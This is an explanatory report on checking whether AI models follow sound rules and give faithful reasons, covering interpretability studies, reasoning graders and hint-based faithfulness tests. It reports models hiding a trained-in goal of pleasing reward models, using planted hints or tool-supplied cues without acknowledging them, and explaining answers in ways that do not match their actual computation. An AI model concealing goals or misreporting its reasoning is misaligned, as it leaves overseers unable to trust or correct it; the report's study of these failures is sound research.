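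2. Look for high scores on facts outside the reference rule, and for low scores on facts inside it. Facts known to be irrelevant show what a low score looks like. A tester who controls the training can add some columns of random numbers for this purpose.
3. Check every finding by changing the inputs, as in the table below.
4. Build a dedicated test set for each condition, including those whose facts had reassuring scores.

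| Finding | Possible explanations | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| High score for a fact outside the rule | A shortcut or a false alarm | Change only that fact; the output should stay the same |
| Low score for a fact in the rule | The model ignores it, or it doesn't matter in these cases | Vary it in cases where it decides the answer |
| High score for a fact in the rule | The model uses it, correctly or not | Test both sides of the threshold |
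| High scores for two facts that work together | The model may combine them wrongly | Test every combination |

Testers should calculate the attributions themselves if they can. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which a dishonest provider could manipulate the explanations, and they warn that auditing explanations afterwards is hard. Acceptable scores are also weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce them.

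## Reading the rule from inside the network

A network's weights determine how it handles every possible case, so anyone who could read the rule from the weights would not have to infer it from test cases or input scores. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to do this. They look for a *circuit*, a small set of the network's parts that accounts for most of its performance on a task, and try to describe in ordinary terms what each part computes. A correct description would cover even the cases that no tester thought of.

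### Reading and intervening

The evidence comes from *activations*, the numbers that a network's nodes produce as it processes a case. One way to read a quantity from them is a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of activations. If h(x) is the list of activations for applicant x, the researcher looks for weights w that bring w · h(x) as close as possible to, say, the distance to the hospital. If the same weights also approximate the distance for new applicants, the activations contain that information.

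A probe can find a quantity in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. For example, a benefit network might carry the distance through its first layer but not use it after that. A probe can often find several quantities in the same activations, and it can't show which of them the model relies on, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

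To find that out, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the network on two cases and copies some activations from one run into the other. For example, one case might be a woman of 62 who qualifies for the benefit, and the other a woman of 50 whose file is otherwise the same. If certain nodes represent whether the applicant is old enough, copying their values from the younger woman's run into the older woman's should turn the approval into a refusal. *Ablation* is a cruder method in which the researcher sets some activations to zero or to their average and measures how much worse the network performs.

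### Addition on a clock

The best-known success is with *modular addition*, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a "clock" with 113 numbers. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it added nearly all the others correctly.

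From the weights and activations, they worked out how it did this:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that fixes how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
2. It combines the two points using the school formulas
 cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
 sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
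4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

With one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a tiny error could reverse their ranking. With five circles of equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues had both kinds of evidence. The quantities in step 2 explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in weighted sums of the activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything except the five improved it. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 nodes in the network's main layer with the formulas they had worked out, and accuracy did not change.

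The network memorised its training pairs first, and its performance on new pairs stayed poor for thousands of further passes through the data. The method also showed that the circuit for adding was already forming during that time, which the test scores had hidden. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights had begun to remove the memorised answers. This network therefore had much of the rule while it still scored badly, unlike the benefit networks, which scored well without the rule.

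### A second way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many networks trained on this task do not learn the circle method. They used 59 numbers and compared standard transformers with transformers whose *attention* they had fixed at a constant. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, but the standard network used the circle method, which they call the Clock, while the other used a different method they call the Pizza.

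The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 12 and 1 add up to 1, as do 11 and 2, and 8 and 5. The halfway points of all these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre, which crosses the edge of the clock face midway between 12 and 1 and midway between 6 and 7. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the halfway point is on. This requires only averages and absolute values, which a network without working attention can compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply.

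The two methods give a possible answer c different scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 10 and 4, although the two sums differ. The network makes up for this by using several circles in which different pairs are opposite. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles, 91.4 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with all six.

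The extra factor also distinguishes the methods, because only the Pizza's confidence should depend on the difference between the numbers. For single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The Clock formula still explained 75 per cent, so a wrong account of a network can fit it fairly well. Other networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study.

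Both methods are sound. Both networks give the right answer for every pair, so they agree completely with the reference rule and differ only in how they compute it. Someone judging a model's rationale needs to know whether the model treats each condition correctly, and a model can do that with many different internal methods.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models aren't trained specifically to add, and the mechanisms researchers have found in them are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from other sums to see which parts of the model affected the answer. The circuit they found accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on sums it gets right. A probe could read the answer reliably only from the middle layers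 onwards, so they examined the individual neurons in those layers.

About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, the neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they usually raise it above the rest, although no single neuron identifies it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

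They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of neurons did not explain the mistakes. On the sums it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

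The result may depend on how these models represent numbers. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it has no separate digits to add and carry. The researchers also chose the list of patterns themselves and counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the two overlapped by more than 60 per cent.

Anthropic found a similar mixture in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them and then traces which components of the substitute led to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum as near 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

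This method is exact as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate is further off, the answer will have the right last digit but will be wrong by 10 or more. The trace therefore gives testers a reason to check for errors of exactly 10, which they would not have if they knew only the rule of addition and Claude's accuracy.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is arithmetically correct but does not match the trace. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to calculate them in a separate process.

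The trace is not a complete record either. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, that some of what it shows may be produced by the tools rather than the model, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The trace therefore can't rule out that Claude also carries the 1 in a part of the computation that the method misses. Interventions support what the trace does show. The component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation. When the researchers swapped it for the component that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

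### Predicting orbits without the law of force

Unlike the researchers in these examples, who started from a task and looked for the method, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model had learned a particular law. They trained a transformer on ten million sequences from simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

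The simulation used Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a sun and a planet depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

To test whether the model had learned this law, the researchers trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task and examined its predictions for the remaining cases, instead of using an ordinary probe. A model that represents planets as Newton did should need only a few examples to learn the force, because the force is a simple function of quantities it already represents.

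The researchers gave the model 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five new samples, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions in each sample. The program found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. When they did the same with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

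Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because a program that fits formulas to bad predictions will find a different one each time. The comparison was also uneven, because the other model was given the masses and the transformer had little information from which to infer them. A planet's mass hardly affects its path, since a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. But the missing masses can't fully explain the poor predictions, because the predictions were also poor within our own solar system, where the masses don't change.

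A more basic reply is that predicting orbits doesn't require the law of force. Kepler predicted planetary positions accurately, decades before Newton, by treating orbits as ellipses. A model given a long stretch of an orbit can calculate the ellipse and continue it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that transformers do this under some conditions. They first identified a flaw in the original design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol, so the model started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a probe recovered the positions only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86, and a model without accurate positions can't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.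 With a long stretch of orbit as input, their model fitted ellipses. When they limited the input to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force.

A standard approximation shows why the limit matters. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only two positions has everything here except the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a long history, a model can avoid calculating the force.

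Whether a rule is sound depends on what the model is for. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next month, but not to calculate the force on the planet or to predict the motion of two planets large enough to disturb each other. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had learned only as much about the board as that task required. When they trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

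### Several explanations for one network

Even with every activation available, a researcher may find more than one explanation that fits. The distance condition of the welfare benefit gives a small example. Let s be 1 for an in-patient and −1 for an out-patient, and let t be 1 for a hospital less than 50 miles away and −1 for one further away. A network with two hidden nodes can calculate

h₁ = max(0, s + t)

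h₂ = max(0, −s − t)

and accept the applicant when h₁ + h₂ = 2.

One explanation is that h₁ detects nearby in-patients, h₂ detects distant out-patients, and the network pays in either case. Another is that the two nodes together calculate the absolute value of s + t, which shows whether patient type and distance match. Both explanations fit every activation and every decision. Switching off h₁ doesn't distinguish them, because both correctly predict that the network will then refuse people visiting nearby in-patients.

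The circuit itself can also be ambiguous. Suppose a network checks the applicant's age in two separate places and either check is enough. A researcher who keeps only the first check finds that the network still works, and so does one who keeps only the second, so they identify different circuits. A researcher who switches off just one check sees no effect and may wrongly conclude that the check does nothing.

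An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises a problem for mechanistic interpretability as a whole: several internal explanations can fit the same network equally well. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm also depends on the level of detail. Zhong and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm covers such networks.

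For a tester, the ambiguity is harmless when the competing explanations lead to the same decision in every case, as h₁ and h₂ do. It becomes dangerous when the explanations are only approximate, because two circuits that each reproduce 96 per cent of a model's behaviour may disagree about the few applicants for whom age alone decides the outcome. A researcher who claims to have found the rule should therefore state what it predicts for those applicants and run the original network on them to check the prediction.

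### Where the field stands

Many researchers have become less ambitious about recovering complete rules. Google DeepMind's team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses practical safety problems, tries simple methods first, such as probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new methods only when those fail. One reason for caution is that different teams mapped the concepts in the same model and got different results, as *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

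In March 2025, Anthropic called this kind of research one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments", alongside work such as real-time monitoring. In one experiment, its researchers examined a version of Claude trained to pursue the hidden goal of satisfying the biases of the models that reward its answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found internal components that represented it. Anthropic says only that such methods might, with further refinement, help identify worrying reasoning that a model's answers don't show.

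Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In October 2026, he argued that many researchers had misread the evidence in believing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make single neurons nearly uninformative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the central estimate from a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of neurons have "one main job" when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Mowshowitz considers this important work but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

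Readable neurons would make circuits much easier to find, but knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell us the model's rule. Nikankin and colleagues could say what most of the important neurons in Llama3-8B's arithmetic responded to, but they could not tell from this which sums the model would get wrong. Its answer to a particular sum also depended on how strongly dozens of those neurons responded and how their effects added up.

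## Checking the reasons a language model writes

Language models can write out reasons, which the networks in the earlier experiments could not do. Most current models produce a *chain of thought*, written steps leading up to the answer, and they often add an explanation in the answer. Many researchers treat this text as evidence of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

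The reasons a model writes can be *valid*, meaning here that their steps are correct and support the conclusion, without being faithful to what actually produced the answer, and the reverse is also possible. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school was valid, but it didn't match what researchers traced inside the model. If a model wrongly writes that men reach pensionable age at 60, and awards a 62-year-old man a pension for that reason, its reasoning is faithful but invalid.

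Validity and faithfulness also require different tests. A grader has to understand the subject to check validity, but doesn't need access to the model. Checking faithfulness requires running the model again with something changed, but the tester doesn't need to know the right answer.

### Right answers from faulty steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find 15 per cent of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates the result as 12 instead of 16. The two mistakes cancel out, so its answer is correct. The same question can illustrate all four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong reasoning.

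| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 80 × 0.15 = 12, so the answer is 12 | 80 × 0.15 = 12, so the answer is 21 |
| Faulty steps | 80 × 0.2 = 12, so the answer is 12 | 80 × 0.2 = 16, so the answer is 16 |

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) call a right answer with faulty steps a silent failure, because a test that scores only answers counts it as a success. The same fault may produce a wrong answer on the next question. A model that used 0.2 again to find 15 per cent of 60 would answer 12 instead of 9, unless another error cancelled out the first.

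Correct steps can also come before a wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a student's wrong answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. One model correctly derived 18, then, without justification, changed the result to 36 because it had to reach the student's answer.

### How a threshold makes a percentage

Advani measured how common silent failures are in three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The study covers 10,734 written answers to school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The reasoning was flawed in 50 per cent of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55 per cent of Llama-3-8B's and 69 per cent of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

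These figures come from three larger language models, which graded every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Each step received the majority grade. An answer's score is the average of its steps' grades, and Advani called the reasoning flawed if the score was below 0.8. The table shows how this rule and two alternatives would classify some typical answers.

| Steps in the answer | Average | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
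|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, one partly flawed | 0.75 | sound | flawed | flawed |
| 3 steps, one partly flawed | 0.83 | sound | sound | flawed |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.75 | sound | flawed | flawed |
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.80 | sound | sound | flawed |
| 10 steps, two wrong | 0.80 | sound | sound | flawed |

The headline figure does not measure the share of correct answers that depend on a mistake, because a two-step answer with one vague step counts as flawed, while a ten-step answer with two wrong steps counts as sound. Short answers can have only a few possible averages, so a small change in the cut-off could reclassify many of them. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but the headline figures use only 0.8.

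Shukla and colleagues propose a score that a single bad step can lower sharply. It combines the lowest step score with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If nine steps are perfect and one is worthless, the ordinary average is 0.9 but their score is close to zero. That suits a proof, where one false step can invalidate the whole argument, but it would also give a low score to an answer with a harmless mistake in a side remark. They have planned a trial of the score but have not reported results.

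When Advani asked small models to criticise and correct their own reasoning, their scores fell slightly on average. Giving them a text that contained the relevant facts worked much better, but the texts were hand-picked, and a real search would often find worse ones.

Careful-looking prose is not a reliable sign of valid reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as self-correction and expressed doubt in 15,282 answers from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Models trained to reason at length corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of their answers, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for ordinary models, and expressed doubt far more often. But on text questions, answers that expressed doubt were correct 14 percentage points less often than other answers. Models probably express more doubt on hard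 questions. When the researchers compared several answers to the same question, the gap disappeared for the reasoning models.

### Frontier models on hard physics

The most capable models seem to have far fewer silent failures. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They identified the first false step, if any, in each solution by combining the judgements of physicists, who read 174 of the solutions, with those of two AI models, which debated all 237.

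The models gave 154 correct answers, and 24 of the solutions that led to them (16 per cent) contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the mistake did not matter because the model corrected it or dropped that line of argument, the false claim was a side remark, or the answer would have been the same without the mistake. The other two solutions, about 1 per cent of the correct answers, lacked a valid argument.

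One of those two was about whether a resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity. The answer was still correct, because the extra mass of the mute also lowers the frequency.

These figures are not directly comparable with Advani's because the questions, graders and definitions all differ. Changing the definition alone lowers the failure rate in the same physics solutions from 16 per cent, if any false step counts, to 1 per cent, if only mistakes that undermine the argument count. Still, the questions were much harder than school mathematics, so much of the difference is probably real.

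Even experts find it hard to say where an argument goes wrong. In 79 per cent of cases, the human and AI reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error, but when both found one, they named the same step only about half the time.

### Letting another model grade the steps

Few organisations can pay physicists to read every answer, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as graders. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of faulty solutions that a grader flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing scores 50 per cent. When they weren't given the correct answer, the graders averaged 64 per cent, ranging from 53 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 84 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

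When the researchers gave the graders the correct answer, the average rose to 80 per cent, but the graders had mostly got better at noticing wrong answers. The share of solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points among those with a wrong answer and fell by 8 points among the 24 faulty solutions with a right answer, although that fall could be chance.

A program that only compared final answers would do even better on this measure. It would flag the 83 solutions with wrong answers, out of 107 with errors, and pass all 130 sound ones, so its balanced accuracy would be

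(83/107 + 130/130)/2 = 88.8 per cent

Yet it would miss every silent failure, and silent failures are the reason for grading the steps at all.

The researchers then left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the graders false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of these solutions without a key but only 19 per cent with the false one. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share they flagged rose by 58 points, and 83 per cent of the new complaints were about a nonexistent fault in a step in the middle of the argument.

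Answer keys can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found that the official answer was wrong or made no physical sense for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. To test whether a grader can follow an argument, a tester should therefore withhold the official answer from the grader and report results separately for solutions that reach the right answer.

Smaller grader models have trouble locating errors in reasoning, whether or not they are given the correct answer. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The graders identified the first faulty step in 58 to 66 per cent of cases without the answer, and giving them the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

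A model may not recognise bad reasoning that it has just written on purpose. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked each of ten models to write a right answer with a flawed explanation and then judge its own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, but the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05.

### Reasoning about freedom of expression

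Legal arguments are harder to grade than arguments in physics because their steps call for judgement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the state had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

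The researchers tried three prompts. The first gave no advice on method, the second had the model work out the method from the Court's official guide, and the third contained an expert's description of the four steps. Three law students rated how fully each answer dealt with every step, from 1 to 5, using the Court's own judgment for comparison.

| Prompt | Students' rating | Model judges' rating | Correct verdicts (of 22) |
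|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.95 | 3.61 | 18 (82%) |
| Official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 17 (77%) |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 17 (77%) |
| Always "violation" | – | – | 17 (77%) |

The expert's prompt improved the reasoning but not the verdicts, which were no more accurate than always answering "violation". With 22 cases, the difference between 82 and 77 per cent is a single case, too few to show that the prompt made the verdicts worse.

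Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between an answer's rating and whether its verdict was right, and conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of legal reasoning. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the model got only four or five verdicts wrong with each prompt, and the ratings were so noisy that they would correlate poorly with almost anything. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, but nearly all were high, so their agreement was barely better than chance (0.09, where 1 is perfect).

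The three model judges agreed with each other more (0.41), but their ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. They ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did, so they may be good enough for comparing prompts. They are a poor substitute for a person for judging whether a particular answer is well reasoned.

The rating also measures how fully an answer covers the steps, not whether its reasoning is valid. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Türkiye, the model wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful. Unlawfulness would have been enough to find a violation, but the model drew no firm conclusion and went on to the next step. An expert reader could see this fault, but a checklist of steps would not reveal it.

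### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics avoids these problems with graders. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

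People only needed to confirm that the statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. They didn't need to read all 17 million lines, which no person could have done in that time. The proof also doesn't need to be faithful to how Claude arrived at the result, because a valid proof establishes the theorem wherever it came from.

Most decisions can't have such a checker, because their rules contain terms that nobody has defined formally. Nobody can write "necessary in a democratic society", for example, as a formula that settles every case. A program could check the six conditions of the welfare benefit, but then it could also make the decision, and the office would need a model only to read the applicant's papers. Someone also has to translate the facts into logic, and a checker can't tell whether the translation is right. In the tax experiments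 described earlier, handing the logic to a program made GPT-5 worse at questions such as who counts as a dependant.

Without a checker, faithfulness matters again. If the stated reasons did not produce this decision, a valid explanation gives little assurance about the next one, as with the letter to the 62-year-old woman.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness puts something into the prompt that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions its influence. The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which added misleading features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

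In its present form, the test has three steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor thinks it is A.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

One test adds a hint to a question and, when the model switches its answer, measures how often it acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and code that appeared to reveal the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

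Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. People who see only the final answer would miss most of them, and several companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought or none of it. GPT-5.4 returned no summary of its hidden reasoning in half of the human rights cases with the plain prompt.

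Anthropic wrote in its reports on some recent models that these tests no longer worked because the models rarely used the hints. Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this, reporting that all 30 models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most, and they rarely acknowledged doing so, although outsiders can see only summaries of their reasoning.

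All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the test itself. A model that gets a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without needing the hint, and the test then counts it as hiding its use of the hint. Removing questions that a model could solve on a retry shrank the gap to 19 points.

The percentages also depend on which model judges the reasoning. The Redwood study could not reproduce the low figure for DeepSeek-R1 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, but came close to it with the older Claude 3 Opus. One question, for example, was about an elderly patient who refuses insulin. R1's reasoning repeatedly supported respecting the refusal, but R1 chose to ask a court to appoint a guardian, the answer in the planted code. Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful, but Claude 3 Opus did not.

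A hint can also reach a model through material it reads while working. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for advice on matters like a local vote on resettling refugees. Each model received this information in the user's message in some runs and in a software tool's output in others. The researchers checked whether the models wrote in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the advice to the user.

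All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. The gap between information in a message and information from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Not every omission is evidence of a hidden influence, because the answers overall took the user's side only 43 to 58 per cent of the time, and some would probably have done so even if the models had not known the user's preference.

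### Editing the reasoning

A tester can also change the reasoning instead of the question and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests of this kind, in which they cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then let the model finish. They also replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer stays the same in that case, the model didn't need the chain to reach it. The effect of these edits varied greatly from task to task.

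An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the written steps are faithful, because a capable model can answer an easy question without them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this objection in its title. What looks like unfaithfulness may only show that the model is good at the task, and the steps could still correctly describe how it reached the answer.

Other evidence suggests that models often settle on an answer early. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), some models keep writing steps long after they have settled on their answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes could predict this as accurately as a language model that read the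 entire chain of thought.

A model can also depend on its written steps and then misreport their influence. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. These insertions changed the models' answers, but the models did not report the influence. A chain of thought and a later explanation can therefore differ in faithfulness, so a tester should check them separately.

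### When imperfect reasoning is still informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests set the wrong standard. They say reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They tested three small models. When they sampled 16 explanations per question from Gemma 3, at least one explanation mentioned a professor's hint about 90 per cent of the time.

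This is weak support for their argument, because repeated attempts raise the figure automatically. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its explanations would mention it at least once in 16 attempts with probability

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who receives a decision gets one explanation rather than the best of 16. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly helped. The stronger evidence comes from training a model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For two of the three models, in most settings, this changed the answer for at least half of the explanations that could be tested, even though none of them mentioned the hint.

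METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a better reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, and clues that took some working out. One clue was a short puzzle in an email, whose solution plus 4 gave the answer. In 21,272 runs where a model needed written steps to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its working nor mentioned the clue.

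METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which reasoning counted as faithful if it showed every major step, even if it misstated where a step came from. For the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. The claim about the dream is false, but a reader can see that the model was not solving the original problem. A second model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest solutions.

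That is impressive, but most alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If one solution in 100 relied on a clue, only about one alarm in five would be real. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may have made them more likely to mention using them.

The METR results are more reassuring about influences that take effort to work out, such as a plan with several steps, than about those a model can respond to without writing any steps, such as an applicant's name, a user's opinion or the lettering on an X-ray. In METR's tests, the models often didn't mention even the simplest clues, although the second model usually detected their use. For these simpler influences, changing the input and running the model again is a safer test than reading its reasons or relying on feature attributions.

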